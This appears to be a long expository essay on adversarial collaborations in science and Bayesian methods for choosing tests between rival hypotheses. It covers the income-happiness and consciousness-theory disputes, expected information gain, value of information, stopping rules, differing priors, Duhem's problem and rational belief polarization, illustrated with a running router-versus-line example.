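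In 2010 Kahneman and the economist Angus Deaton reported that happiness rises with income up to about $75,000 a year and then stops. They used more than 450,000 responses to a Gallup survey that asked yes-or-no questions about the day before, such as whether people had smiled a lot or felt sad. In 2021 Matthew Killingsworth reported that happiness keeps rising well past $200,000. He collected 1.7 million reports from 33,391 employed American adults, who were prompted on their phones, typically three times a day for several weeks, to rate how they felt on a continuous scale from very bad to very good.

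Killingsworth, Kahneman and Mellers (2023), in *Income and emotional well-being*, started by agreeing that both patterns were real and that Killingsworth's measure was the more sensitive. To explain how both could be true, they proposed that money stops helping an unhappy minority at some point but keeps helping a happier majority. They also agreed in advance where the leveling off should appear in Killingsworth's data. Kahneman and Deaton's threshold was at most $90,000, or $97,000 after adjusting for inflation, so the three researchers divided incomes at $100,000.

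The prediction held. Among people at the 15th percentile of happiness for their income bracket, the slope relating happiness to the logarithm of income was 1.90 below $100,000 and only 0.34 above it. At the 30th percentile the slope barely changed, from 1.33 to 1.21. At the 85th percentile, happiness rose faster above $100,000 than below, which none of the three had expected. Killingsworth had missed this because he plotted averages, in which the flattening among the least happy and the steepening among the happiest roughly cancel out.

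Kahneman and Deaton's mistake is more instructive. Their high-income respondents averaged 89% of the maximum score on the positive questions, so the survey could hardly register a happy person becoming happier. Killingsworth and colleagues compare it to a cognitive test that nearly all healthy people pass. Such a test measures dementia, and treating it as a measure of intelligence would be a mistake. The Gallup questions measured unhappiness, which does level off as income rises, so the two sides had used the same word for different quantities.

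This was a weaker test than the two earlier ones because the researchers collected no new data, Killingsworth had already analyzed the data they used, and Deaton took no part. Arslan (2024), in *The miseries that remain may yet be alleviated*, also objects that they took the $100,000 threshold from the older study and never estimated it from the newer one. Their method fits a separate line on each side of the threshold and doesn't require the lines to meet, so it allows happiness to jump at $100,000. Fixing the threshold beforehand did keep them from searching for one that gave the result they wanted, but the result can't show that the change happens at $100,000 rather than at some other income.

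The whole effect is also small. Median happiness at $250,000 is about five points higher, on a 100-point scale, than at $15,000.

### Two theories of consciousness

The largest of these projects took seven years. According to global neuronal workspace theory, which Stanislas Dehaene and his colleagues developed, people become conscious of something when regions at the front of the brain broadcast it to the rest. Giulio Tononi and his colleagues developed integrated information theory by starting from features of experience, such as its unity, and asking what kind of physical network could produce them. The theory's proponents think the activity that matters for consciousness occurs in a "hot zone" toward the back of the brain.

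The Cogitate Consortium arranged the test. Proponents of both theories helped develop the predictions, and the consortium's three leaders, who belonged to neither camp, designed the framework. The volunteers looked at pictures while researchers recorded their brain activity with one of three methods: magnetic resonance imaging, which tracks blood flow; magnetoencephalography, which detects the brain's magnetic fields; and electrodes that surgeons had placed in the brains of epilepsy patients.

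Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*, published the results in Nature. There were 256 participants, and both theories got some things right and some things wrong. The University of Birmingham's *Landmark study puts leading theories of consciousness to the test* describes the failures:

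- Workspace theory implied that the front of the brain should carry what people were seeing. It carried the category of a picture, but not its orientation or exactly which picture it was, although people could see both.
- Workspace theory also predicted a burst of activity there when a picture disappeared. The researchers didn't find one.
- Integrated information theory predicted that early and mid-level visual areas at the back of the brain would stay synchronized while a person saw the picture. They didn't.

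A missing signal is often weak evidence, because the instruments may have failed to detect it. *Beyond Cortical Signatures* (2026) explains why this objection doesn't apply to the missing burst. The design had a built-in check that the equipment could have detected the burst, since the same sites at the front of the brain responded strongly when pictures appeared, and other regions responded when the pictures disappeared.

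The adversaries were less strictly separated from the data than the 2001 protocol recommends. The consortium's site, ARC-COGITATE, lists Melanie Boly both as a proponent of integrated information theory and as the lead investigator at one of the sites that recorded from electrodes, although other people did the analyses. The consortium also registered the fourth version of its plan in 2022, after presenting early results. It had divided the data into one part for refining the analysis and another for checking it. This is sensible for complicated recordings, but it means that "before seeing the data" refers only to the part held back for checking.

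The New York Times (2025) reports that Hakwan Lau, a neuroscientist with his own theory of consciousness, reviewed the manuscript in July 2023, before the paper was published, and complained that the consortium hadn't specified carefully enough where in the brain it would test each prediction. In September, Lau and others called integrated information theory pseudoscience in an open letter with 124 signatories, and argued that the experiment hadn't tested the theory's fundamental claims. Tononi and his colleagues later replied that the letter had "much fervor and little fact". Dehaene's side published its own interpretation of the data.

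The critics did have a good point about which theories the experiment could separate. The psychologist Joel Snyder said that other theories could have generated the same predictions. *Beyond Cortical Signatures* gives the example of some "higher-order" theories, which share workspace theory's prediction about the front of the brain. If that prediction had succeeded, the result would have favored workspace theory over Tononi's, but not over these higher-order theories. A 2021 survey counted 29 theories of consciousness, and proponents of two of them had agreed to take part. Even so, the experiment found specific errors in both theories, which decades of separate research had not done. Gibbons, McBride and colleagues (2026) plan to test the same two theories in monkeys and mice, as described in *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*.

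### Whether anyone changes their mind

Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025), in *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, asked participants in adversarial collaborations about their experiences. They contacted 87 people from 18 projects, and 29 from 13 projects replied. About 34% said they or their adversary had shifted their beliefs, 24% said nobody had, and 41% said it was complicated. People rarely abandoned a theory, and more often learned when their own view holds and when the other side's does. One arbiter who had overseen several projects thought both sides had usually been exaggerating beforehand.

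None of the 29 said that the results favored the other side, and five complained that their adversary hadn't moved far enough. It would be a remarkable coincidence if none of them had lost. Isch and colleagues suggest motivated reasoning as one explanation. Another possible explanation is that people who suspect their theory is weak decline to take part, or to answer surveys about it.

The respondents were otherwise positive. They found the work harder than an ordinary project, mostly because agreeing on methods took so long, but nobody rated the result as worse than their usual research. Twenty-seven said they would do it again, nine of them only under particular conditions. These figures should be discounted heavily, because every respondent came from a project that had been published or was close to it, and nobody who had given up on one replied. The survey also relied on people's memories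 of what they used to believe. Probabilities collected from them before and after the study would have been much better evidence.

### What a model would have to learn

A model that helps people choose a test should compare their measurements before it compares their theories. Sometimes the published papers contain enough information to do this. Anyone who read both papers on income could have noticed that one scale barely distinguished between people with high scores. In the goal-setting dispute, the model would have had to identify what was missing from the papers and request it.

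The model would also need to consider answers that neither side has offered. In the disputes over goals, conjunction errors and income, the best explanation was that both results were real and some condition determined which one appeared. Training that rewards a model only for saying which of two people is right gives it no incentive to look for that condition. Its hypotheses should include at least one such as "both findings are correct, and the procedure explains the difference".

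Choosing tests purely by how far the two sides' predictions diverge can also miss errors that both sides share. Kahneman and Hertwig predicted the same result for "who are", so a strict rule would have dropped it from the first experiment. They were both wrong, and the result was an early sign that their shared understanding was incomplete. A model might reasonably spend a small part of the budget on conditions where everyone expects the same result, especially if nobody has tested them.

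There are few examples to learn from. Isch et al. searched the literature in 2022 and added projects that colleagues recommended, but found only 18 to contact. That is far too few for fine-tuning, though it might be enough for a small test of whether a model, given the conflicting papers from before a collaboration, can identify the difference that the adversaries eventually found. The famous cases would make poor test items because their outcomes are almost certainly in a current model's training data.

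## Scoring candidate tests by information, cost and consequence

Once two sides have several tests they would both accept, they have to pick one. They can't choose by likelihood ratio, because each ratio belongs to a particular result, and nobody knows the result yet. The usual score is expected information gain, which is how much a test would reduce uncertainty about the hypotheses, averaged over its possible results. Dennis Lindley proposed it in *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment* (1956), for research that aims "not to reach decisions but rather to gain knowledge about the world".

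### Expected information gain

Lindley's measure uses Shannon's entropy, H. For a test d with possible results y, it is the entropy of the hypotheses now, minus the average entropy afterwards:

$$\mathrm{EIG}(d) = H(\text{hypothesis}) - \sum_y P(y \mid d)\, H(\text{hypothesis} \mid y, d)$$

Before Ana and Ben's cable test, someone who thinks the router and the line are equally likely to be at fault has one bit of uncertainty. With the agreed probabilities of 0.7 and 0.2, the overall chance of a smooth film is 0.45. A smooth film would leave 0.76 bits of uncertainty and a stalled one 0.85, for a weighted average of 0.81. The test would therefore reduce uncertainty by 0.19 bits on average.

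The table compares this with Ana's wireless test and with a third idea, counting tonight's stalls to see whether there are more than last night.

| Test and result | Probability if router is failing | Probability if line is overloaded | Uncertainty about the result | Expected information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film plays over cable | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.99 bits | 0.19 bits |
| Film stalls over wireless | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.61 bits | 0.014 bits |
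| More stalls than last night | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 bit | 0 |

The cable test is about 13 times as informative as the wireless test. Counting stalls yields no information, although its result is the hardest of the three to predict. *Modern Bayesian Experimental Design* (2023) expresses expected information gain as the current uncertainty about the result minus the uncertainty that would remain for someone who knew which hypothesis was true. For counting stalls, the difference is zero because even if Ana knew for certain that the router was failing, she would still have no idea whether tonight would be worse than last night.

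One strategy is to choose the test with the most unpredictable result, which *Optimal experimental design* (2024) calls maximum entropy sampling. This selects the most informative test if all the tests are equally noisy, but otherwise it can select the noisiest one instead.

Using a different measure of information wouldn't make the third test, the stall count, informative. *On the Measure of the Information in a Statistical Experiment* (Ginebra, 2007) sets out minimal requirements for such measures and concludes that every measure that meets them amounts to measuring how much the likelihood ratio varies from one result to another. For the stall count, the ratio doesn't vary, because it is 1 whatever the result.

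The score depends on the prior, so people with different priors will score the same test differently. For someone who is already 90% sure that the router is failing, the cable test yields only 0.07 bits. The score depends even more on the outcome model, which is the formula, simulator or language model that supplies the probability of each result under each hypothesis. If the true probabilities of a smooth film were 0.5 and 0.4, the cable test would yield only 0.007 bits.

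### Designs for telling models apart

Scientific theories are often equations with adjustable numbers, called parameters. Such theories are harder to tell apart than Ana's and Ben's hypotheses, because adjusting the parameters lets each equation fit many different results.

Box and Hill (1967), in *Discrimination among Mechanistic Models*, distinguished research that tries to discover a mechanism from research that only needs to estimate a process's output. For the first kind, they proposed that the experimenter give each model a probability, run the experiment expected to reduce the entropy of those probabilities the most, update them and repeat. The expected reduction was hard to compute exactly, so they maximized an upper limit on it, which grows as the models' predictions differ more relative to the noise. The limit is 0.40 bits for the cable test and 0.03 bits for the wireless test.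 Both figures are about twice the true gain, so the cable test still ranks first.

In 1975 the statisticians Anthony Atkinson and Valerii Fedorov proposed a criterion called T-optimality, which doesn't need a probability for each model. It assumes that one model is true, with known parameters, and that the rival's parameters are adjusted to fit it as closely as possible. The best design is the one that leaves the largest squared gap between the two after this fitting. Suppose a reaction rate actually rises in a straight line from 0 to 10 as the temperature goes up, and the rival model is a constant rate. If a chemist measures only at the middle temperature, a constant of 5 fits perfectly. If the chemist splits the measurements evenly between the two extremes, the best constant is still 5, but it is wrong by 5 every time. The drawback is that somebody has to decide which model to treat as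 true, and the best design may depend on that choice.

Psychologists have developed Box and Hill's sequential approach into adaptive design optimization. *Knowing what to know* describes a procedure in which the experimenter first specifies prior probabilities for the models and their parameters. A program then picks the most informative stimulus, records the response and updates the probabilities by Bayes' rule. The updated probabilities become the prior for the next trial.

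The standard example is forgetting. People forget quickly at first and then more slowly, and several equations describe this about equally well. In the power model, the probability of recalling a word after t seconds is $a(t+1)^{-b}$. In the exponential model, it is $ae^{-bt}$. With plausible ranges for a and b, the two models can produce such similar curves that nobody can tell by looking which delay would best distinguish them.

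*Better data with fewer participants and trials* (Cavagnaro, Tang and colleagues, 2009) simulated a person who forgets exponentially. A program chose one delay at a time and observed 30 attempts at recall after each. The first delay, 16 seconds, gave a misleading result that lowered the probability of the exponential model from 50% to 35%. The program then chose about 96 seconds twice. The simulated person remembered nothing either time, which is much more likely under the exponential model, and its probability rose to 70% and then 98%. The program needed 90 observations to pass 95%. With random delays, a typical simulation took 180 to reach 90%.

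Real people were less cooperative. Cavagnaro, Pitt and Myung, in *Adaptive Design Optimization in Experiments with People*, added a hyperbolic model, $a/(1+bt)$, and ran the same experiment four times with five students each. The students tried to remember six words while reading other words aloud for between 1 and 40 seconds. Each experiment began with the models equally likely and ended with these probabilities:

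| Experiment | Power | Exponential | Hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.093 | 0.525 | 0.382 |
| 2 | 0.886 | 0.029 | 0.085 |
| 3 | 0.151 | 0.343 | 0.507 |
| 4 | 0.996 | 0.001 | 0.003 |

Cavagnaro, Pitt and Myung say that the second and fourth experiments support the power model more definitively than any others they know of, and that the other two are inconclusive. This seems to overstate the evidence for the power model. If everyone forgets according to the same kind of curve, the likelihood ratios from the experiments can be multiplied together. The product for the first three slightly favors the hyperbolic model over the power model, so the case for the power model depends on the five people in the fourth experiment.

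The trouble probably came from differences between people. Each of the five stages in an experiment tested a different student, so an unusually good or bad memory could look like evidence for one of the curves. Testing the same person at every stage would help. Different people may also forget according to different curves. *Designing optimal behavioral experiments using machine learning* reports a similar result for three models of individual behavior. Among people who took the optimized experiment, 37% fitted one model best, 45% another and 18% the third. The optimized designs also tended to leave less uncertainty than the baseline designs about which model fitted a person.

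Cavagnaro, Pitt and Myung also point out that the delays that best separated their three models might be poor for separating the power model from, say, a logarithmic one. They recommend the method for choosing among a few strong competitors, not for exploring.

Within those limits, calculation seems to beat expert judgment. *Computational optimization of associative learning experiments* describes a 2018 study by Balietti and colleagues, who asked experts in economics and behavioral science to choose two settings of an economic game so that rival models' predictions would differ as much as possible. The experts' design was more expensive and less informative than the computed one.

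### Information about the hypothesis and about its parameters

Someone who doesn't know whether forgetting follows a power curve or an exponential one doesn't know a and b either. An experiment can reduce both kinds of uncertainty. Yuh, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Model Discovery with Language Models*, write the total information as a sum:

$$I(Y; M, \Theta) = I(Y; M) + I(Y; \Theta \mid M)$$

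Here Y is the result, M is the hypothesis and Θ stands for its parameters. I(Y; M) is the expected information about which hypothesis is true. I(Y; Θ | M) is the expected information about the parameters within each hypothesis, averaged over the hypotheses.

A test can score well on this total without helping to settle a dispute. Suppose the fault in the flat is equally likely to be mild or severe, whether it is a failing router or an overloaded line. An hour of streaming over Wi-Fi will stall more than five times with probability 0.9 if the fault is severe and 0.1 if it is mild. Averaged over severity, the probability is 0.5 for either fault, so the test is expected to yield 0.53 bits about how severe the fault is and none about where it is.

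If the cable test reveals nothing about severity, its total is still 0.19 bits, so a program that maximizes the total will measure severity first. Repeating the severity test would then yield another 0.21 bits, which is also more than the cable test. The program would spend at least two evenings measuring severity before it ran a test that helped settle the argument. For Ana and Ben, severity is what *Modern Bayesian Experimental Design* calls a "nuisance parameter", a quantity that a model needs but the experimenter doesn't want to learn about.

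In *Active inference and artificial reasoning* (2025), Friston, Da Costa and colleagues show a milder version of the problem in simulations. A program plays a game with three colored balls and can look at only one at a time. It picks a color and is told whether it was correct. The correct color depends on a hidden rule: if the middle ball is red, the answer is the left ball's color; if it is blue, the answer is the right ball's color; and if it is green, the answer is green. The program starts with 81 candidate rules of this form. It scores each move by the information the move is expected to give about the colors of the balls in this round, the parameters linking situations to feedback, and which of the 81 rules is in force.

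In the game that Friston and colleagues examine most closely, the program with the complete score identified the rule on trial 18. When they removed only the information about rules from the score, two candidate rules remained after 32 trials. Learning about parameters had eliminated most of the bad candidates, but the reduced score did not specifically favor observations that would distinguish the last two. Disputes between people usually begin at this stage, with a few candidates that all fit what is already known.

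This comparison comes from a single sequence of cues, though. When Friston and colleagues removed both the information about rules and the information about parameters, the average time to discover the rule over 64 games rose from 19.4 trials to 28.5. This shows that the two are useful together, but not how much each contributes.

Yuh and colleagues found that including the parameters can help. In their system, a language model proposes equations for a simulated scientific process, and a numerical program fits them and chooses the next experiment. One set of runs compared four ways of choosing experiments. The table gives the final prediction error as a percentage of the error from choosing experiments at random.

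| What the program maximized | Enzyme reactions | Ecological and statistical processes | Forces and motion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both kinds of information | 49% | 18% | 0.2% |
| Information about which equation | 65% | 19% | 23% |
| Information about parameters | 55% | 29% | 10% |

Maximizing information about both the equation and its parameters did best on all three benchmarks, and on two of them, information about parameters alone beat information about the equation alone. The very large advantage in the last column may not be reliable, because the other methods nearly caught up on that benchmark by the end of a separate set of runs. More importantly, the benchmarks measured prediction error. Someone who wants to predict a reaction rate needs accurate parameters even after finding the right equation, but someone who wants to know which of two people is right can often stop sooner. Cavagnaro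 and colleagues say in the paper on simulated forgetting that the experiment with the most precise parameter estimates may not be the best one for telling models apart.

Learning the parameters can help settle a dispute indirectly. While a and b are uncertain, the power and exponential curves overlap at almost every delay, and estimating a and b more precisely can reveal the delays at which the curves differ. A program that picks each test only for its immediate information about the hypothesis ignores this benefit. Planning several tests ahead would account for it but take much more computation.

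### What a test is worth to a decision

Lindley's measure suits people who simply want to know. *Bayesian Adaptive Exploration* explains that he later made it part of a more general theory, in which the experimenter can put any goal in place of information. If the goal is a good decision, the relevant score is the value of information, which the decision theorist Ronald Howard defined in 1966. It is how much better a decision is expected to turn out if a test is run first, before subtracting the cost of the test:

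$$\mathrm{VOI}(d) = \sum_y P(y \mid d)\, \max_a \mathbb{E}[u \mid a, y] \; - \; \max_a \mathbb{E}[u \mid a]$$

The letter a stands for an action and u for its payoff. The right-hand term is the expected payoff of the best action now. The sum is the expected payoff if the person sees the result and then picks the best action.

Suppose the flat gains £100 if the true fault is dealt with and nothing if the wrong one is. At even priors, acting without a test gains £50 on average. With the cable test, an undecided person would replace the router if the film played smoothly and complain to the provider if it stalled. That is the right choice 70% of the time if the router is failing and 80% of the time if the line is overloaded, so the expected payoff rises to £75 and the test is worth £25. The wireless test is worth £5, and counting stalls is worth nothing.

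For someone who is 90% sure that the router is failing, acting now is worth £90. A smooth film would make them 97% sure, and a stalled one 77% sure. They would replace the router in either case, so the test is worth nothing to them, even though it is expected to yield 0.07 bits of information.

With these payoffs, a single cable test can change someone's decision only if they start between 22% and 73%. Ana starts at 80% and Ben at 20%, so the test wouldn't change either decision, despite its high information gain. But if replacing a good router also wasted £80, Ana would need to be at least 64% sure before buying a new one. A stalled film would lower her to 60%, so she would switch to complaining. The test would then be worth £4.80 to her, even though the probabilities and the information gain would be the same.

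The value of a perfect forecast is the most that any test could be worth. *ECE 307*, a University of Illinois course on engineering decisions, uses the example of an investor who can consult a clairvoyant whose forecasts are always correct. If the investor already prefers a high-risk stock, a forecast of a rising market adds nothing because the choice stays the same. The benefit comes from forecasts that would change the investor's mind. If the right choice pays £100 and the wrong one pays nothing, a clairvoyant would be worth £50 to an undecided person and £10 to someone who is 90% sure. If every available test costs more than the clairvoyant would be worth, there is no need to compare them.

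Information gain and value can also rank tests differently for the same person. Suppose the router keeps an error log that shows an error with probability 0.4 if the router is failing and never if it is working. At even priors, reading the log yields 0.24 bits, compared with 0.19 for the cable test, but it is worth £20, compared with £25 for the cable test. An error would make the undecided person certain that the router is failing, and information gain gives certainty a lot of weight. Value depends on how often the result points to the right action, and the cable test's result does so more often.

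The two scores agree for one unusual kind of decision. *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design* (2026) describes a person who must announce a probability for each possibility, and whose reward is the logarithm of the probability they gave to the true one. For that person, the value of a test equals its expected information gain, because every change in belief changes the best announcement. This is a reasonable model of a scientist whose findings will feed into many later decisions that nobody can list yet, but a poor model of two flatmates deciding whether to buy a router.

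### Cost, and when to stop

Cost is easy to subtract from value of information because both are in the same units. Suppose a technician could test the line and would report it clear with probability 0.95 if the router is failing and 0.2 if the line is overloaded. At even priors, the visit yields 0.48 bits, two and a half times as much as the cable test, and is worth £37.50. If the visit costs £15 and an evening with the cable costs £2 in lost time, the net values are £22.50 for the visit and £23 for the cable test, so the less informative test is slightly better. If we had only information gain, we would have to decide how many pounds a bit is worth, and the choice between the tests would depend on that figure.

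Cost also determines when to stop testing. One approach is to continue until one hypothesis is probable enough. Sidik (1972), in *Kullback-Leibler Information Function and the Sequential Selection of Experiments*, combined the decision to stop with the choice of the next experiment. After each experiment, a rule determines whether the experimenter stops and chooses the most probable model, or updates the probabilities and runs the experiment with the highest expected information.

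The amount of testing needed depends heavily on the threshold. Friston and colleagues had their program commit to a rule when the odds in its favor reached $e^{16}$, or about nine million to one. If the router is failing, Ana and Ben would need roughly four weeks of cable tests to reach those odds, compared with about six evenings to reach a probability of 95%.

Even with such a strict threshold, the program committed to a wrong rule after only six trials in one of the 64 games. At odds of nine million to one, an error in 64 games should be almost impossible, so the program's probabilities were probably much too extreme, although Friston and colleagues present the error as the ordinary risk of jumping to conclusions. Raising the threshold further would be a clumsy fix. A person or a language model with a faulty outcome model would have the same problem, because the calculated odds would keep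 growing with every test, whether or not the conclusion was right.

The other approach is to stop when no remaining test is worth running. After one film plays smoothly over the cable, a person who began undecided is 78% sure that the router is failing. Another evening with the cable couldn't change the decision, so the person should buy a router. If the person had waited to be 95% sure, they would have kept testing for several more evenings, which would have been very unlikely to change what they did.

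This rule can stop testing too early if it considers only one test at a time. A single evening's test is worth nothing to the person who is 90% sure. But three stalled films in a row would lower their confidence to 32%, and they would complain to the provider instead. A plan to run up to three independent tests is therefore worth about £2.70. It is sensible to check whether repeating a cheap test a few times could change the decision before giving up on it.

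Ana and Ben should write down their stopping rule with their predictions, before the first film. Otherwise each will be tempted to ask for one more evening whenever the latest result favors the other.

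## Why a well-chosen test may move one side and not the other

Suppose Ana and Ben are further apart than before, with Ana 90% sure that the router is failing and Ben 10% sure. If a film plays smoothly over the cable, Ana moves to 97% and Ben to 28%. Ben still thinks the line is the more likely cause, even though he has made no mistake. He would need a film to play smoothly in five independent tests in a row to be more than 95% sure that the router is failing.

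Even Ana gives five in a row a probability of only 15%, and Ben gives it less than 2%. If Ana is right about the router, it will take about ten evenings on average to bring Ben to 95%, because some films will stall anyway.

Ana and Ben each expect only about 0.07 bits from the cable test, because neither is undecided. Averaging their opinions would treat them as one undecided person, who would start at 50% and expect 0.19 bits.

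### Whose prior to use

People with different priors can also rank tests differently. If the router is failing, its error log has a 40% chance of showing it, and the log never gives a false alarm. Suppose the provider has a meter that detects an overloaded line with the same 40% chance and no false alarms. The last two columns of the table below show the probability of a failing router that each person expects the other to assign, on average, after the test.

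| Test | Information for Ana | Information for Ben | Where Ana expects Ben to end up | Where Ben expects Ana to end up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cable | 0.07 bits | 0.07 bits | 20% | 82% |
| Router log | 0.07 bits | 0.15 bits | 40% | 85% |
| Line meter | 0.15 bits | 0.07 bits | 15% | 60% |

Ana would learn most from the meter, which could prove her wrong, and Ben would learn most from the log. If they wanted to persuade each other, Ana would choose the log and Ben would choose the meter. Any score based on one person's prior therefore favors one side, and so does a score that a language model computes from its own prior instead of theirs.

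In this case, Ana and Ben can avoid the problem by running both checks. Whichever fault is real, there is a 40% chance that one of the checks will reveal it and settle the disagreement. Otherwise both checks find nothing, the two results cancel out, and neither person's opinion changes. They agree on these chances, although they disagree about how useful each check would be alone.

The last two columns follow a general rule. *Information Validates the Prior* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2020) proves that each person should expect evidence to move the other person's belief toward the first person's prior, and better evidence to move it further. A particular result can widen the gap between them, but both should expect the gap to shrink on average. Before the cable test, the gap is 80 percentage points. Ana expects it to fall to 70, and Ben expects 72.

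People seem to underestimate how much more a better test would move someone who disagrees with them. In *How People Think Others Update Beliefs* (Agranov and Detkova, 2026), about 200 Americans learned how likely some earlier participants thought a factual statement was, then predicted those participants' average opinion after a hint that was either 65% or 90% accurate. They expected the hint to bring the others closer to their own view, but hardly more so when it was the more accurate one. Under Bayes' rule, someone who thinks a statement is 90% likely to be true should expect a person who thinks it 10% likely to move to 13% on average after the weaker hint and to 41% after the stronger one. People who don't see this difference may decide too early that a good test isn't worth proposing to an opponent.

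### Testing to change a decision

Often it is enough to change what the other person does. In *On the evidence needed to reach agreed action between adversaries*, Lindley and Singpurwalla (1991) consider a manufacturer who offers to run an agreed type of experiment, hoping to change a consumer's view and therefore the consumer's decision. They calculate how much testing the manufacturer should do, with applications including drug testing and quality control. The manufacturer needs its own prior to predict the results and the consumer's prior to predict the response. It also needs to know what would satisfy the consumer, an explicit requirement in Lindley and Singpurwalla's *Adversarial Life Testing* (1993).

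Ana is in the manufacturer's position if Ben will agree to a new router once he is more than 50% sure that the old one is failing. She has to decide how many evenings of cable tests to offer him. If she is right about the router, her chances are:

| Evenings agreed in advance | Smooth films needed to persuade Ben | Chance of getting them |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 49% |
| 3 | 3 | 34% |
| 4 | 3 | 65% |
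| 5 | 4 | 53% |
| 6 | 4 | 74% |

Three evenings are worse than two because two smooth films out of three would leave Ben at 34%, so the third evening can undo a success from the first two but can't make up for a failure. Burt's *Towards agreement* studies a class of people with different priors and finds the same effect: more data can lower the chance that all of them reach the correct decision. Burt therefore looks for the sample size beyond which that chance never falls below a target. If Ana wants at least a 60% chance, four evenings are enough, five are not, and six or more always are.

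Two people who want the same thing can still need different amounts of data. Etzioni and Kadane (1993), in *Optimal Experimental-Design for Anothers Analysis*, ask how one person should design a study that someone else will analyze, when both want to minimize the same kind of error but have different priors. Suppose Ana will record the minutes lost to stalls each evening, and Ben will estimate the long-run average. The minutes lost vary from evening to evening with a standard deviation of 10. Ana's prior for the average is 30 minutes and Ben's is 10, each with a standard deviation of 5. By Bayes' rule, after n evenings Ben gives the data a weight of n/(n + 4) and his prior the rest. After four evenings, Ana therefore expects his estimate to be 20, only halfway from his prior to hers.

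If Ben shared her prior, Ana would expect his estimate after four evenings to have an average squared error of 12.5. Given his actual prior, she would expect that accuracy only after 23 evenings. Ben thinks four are enough, so they will probably disagree about how many evenings the study needs as well as about the stalls.

### When a failed prediction hurts the wrong assumption

Streaming a film over the cable provides evidence about the router only if the laptop works. Duhem argued that every experiment tests a hypothesis together with auxiliary assumptions, which are the background claims needed to draw a prediction from it. If the prediction fails, we can infer that the hypothesis or at least one of the assumptions is false, but not which. When a film stalls over the cable, Ana can blame the laptop. The philosopher Imre Lakatos thought scientists protect the core of a theory by blaming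 auxiliary assumptions, and Mayo (1996) notes in *Error and the Growth of Experimental Knowledge* that he conceded they could protect any core theory this way.

The philosopher Jon Dorling argued in 1979 that Bayes' rule can show which assumption to blame when a prediction fails. His example is the observation that the moon was gradually speeding up. Laplace calculated that Newton's theory accounted for this, which astronomers considered a triumph. Adams later found an oversight in the calculation, which meant the same observation contradicted the theory, yet astronomers treated it as a minor embarrassment.

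*Further Illustrations of the Bayesian Solution of Duhem's Problem* (Dorling, 1982) gives a simpler version of the calculation. Newton's theory has a prior probability of 0.9, and the auxiliary assumption that other influences, such as tidal friction, are too small to matter has a prior of 0.6. Dorling estimates that only 2% of the rivals to Newton's theory, weighted by probability, would produce the effect without such influences. The chances given below for the result are relative to its chance when other influences matter.

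| Newton's theory | Other influences | Prior | Relative chance of the result | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | Negligible | 0.54 | 0 | 0 |
| True | Important | 0.36 | 1 | 0.36 |
| False | Negligible | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.0012 |
| False | Important | 0.04 | 1 | 0.04 |

The products add up to 0.4012. Of that total, 0.36 comes from the cases where Newton's theory is true, so the theory's probability falls only from 90% to 89.7%, while the auxiliary assumption's falls from 60% to 0.3%. The astronomers were also right, because tides slow the earth's rotation, which makes the moon seem to speed up.

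Newton's theory survives because its rivals predict the result no better, not because it started out more probable. Even if it starts at 0.6 and the auxiliary hypothesis at 0.9, the theory falls only to 0.56, while the auxiliary falls to 0.07. Dorling contrasts this with Marx's prediction that workers' living standards would decline. Plausible rival theories predicted that they would rise, so the failure seriously damaged Marx's theory.

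A test designed to separate two theories is more like the second case, because the rival does predict the result. Changing the 0.02 in the table to 1 lowers the probability of Newton's theory to 78%. If astronomers had also been 99% sure that other influences were negligible, it would have fallen to 8%. The same failed prediction can therefore damage a theory slightly or severely, depending on how thoroughly people have checked the auxiliary assumption.

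Mayo rather dismissively calls this "Dorling's Homework Problem". The priors are Dorling's guesses about how astronomers would have bet. He shows that moderate changes to them make little difference, but someone defending a theory after a failure can usually find priors that excuse it. The calculation shows that blaming an auxiliary *can* be rational. Ana could show that she is being rational in blaming the laptop only if she had said, before the film stalled, how much she trusted it.

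A successful prediction can also count against the theory behind it. Dorling imagines a subject in an extrasensory perception (ESP) laboratory who guesses a thousand cards without a mistake. Even believers in ESP say that the ability is delicate and conditions are rarely ideal, so a perfect score is better evidence of cheating than of ESP. Someone certain that nobody could have cheated would instead take the score as evidence for ESP.

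### Moving apart on the same evidence

Jern, Chang and Kemp (2014), in *Belief polarization is not always irrational*, work out when two people who reason correctly can move further apart after seeing the same evidence. In one of their examples, two people glance at an unfinished chess game between Smith and Jones and agree that white is winning. The one who thinks Smith is playing white becomes surer that Smith is the stronger player, while the one who thinks Jones is playing white becomes surer that Jones is.

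They disagree about a third factor that affects what the evidence means. If they differed only in how probable they thought each hypothesis was, and agreed on how probable each result was under each hypothesis, the evidence would have to move them in the same direction, so they couldn't both move toward each other's view. Ana and Ben both become more confident in the router explanation after a smooth film and less confident after a stalled one.

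Jern and colleagues apply this to a well-known experiment from 1979. Supporters and opponents of the death penalty read about two fictional studies, one finding that it deters crime and one finding that it doesn't. Supporters became surer that it does, and opponents surer that it doesn't. Psychologists have often treated this as plain irrationality.

Suppose, though, that each reader thinks most experts disagree with them. If the experts are right, a study finds the truth 90% of the time. If they are wrong, their bias makes a study equally likely to support either conclusion. The probability of one study for and one against, in a given order, is 9% if the experts are right and 25% if they are wrong. The mixed result is therefore evidence that the experts are wrong, which each reader takes as support for their own view. With Jern and colleagues' priors, a supporter who starts at 80% rises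 to 88%, and an opponent who starts at 20% falls to 12%.

Nobody knows whether the readers in 1979 reasoned like this, and Jern and colleagues don't claim that they did. They ran their own experiment with 417 people to control the assumptions. Participants saw how common four diseases were, two in each of two classes, and judged which class a patient's disease belonged to. They then saw two contradictory test results. In one condition, one result pointed to a common disease in the more likely class and the other to a rare disease in the less likely class. The second result was probably a false alarm, so participants should have become more certain that the disease belonged to the more likely class.

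When the researchers reminded participants that the tests couldn't both be accurate, 43% became more certain, compared with 22% in a control condition where the results named only the classes. Without the reminder, participants most often became less certain, which was a mistake. The experiment shows that people can use background information this way, but many don't.

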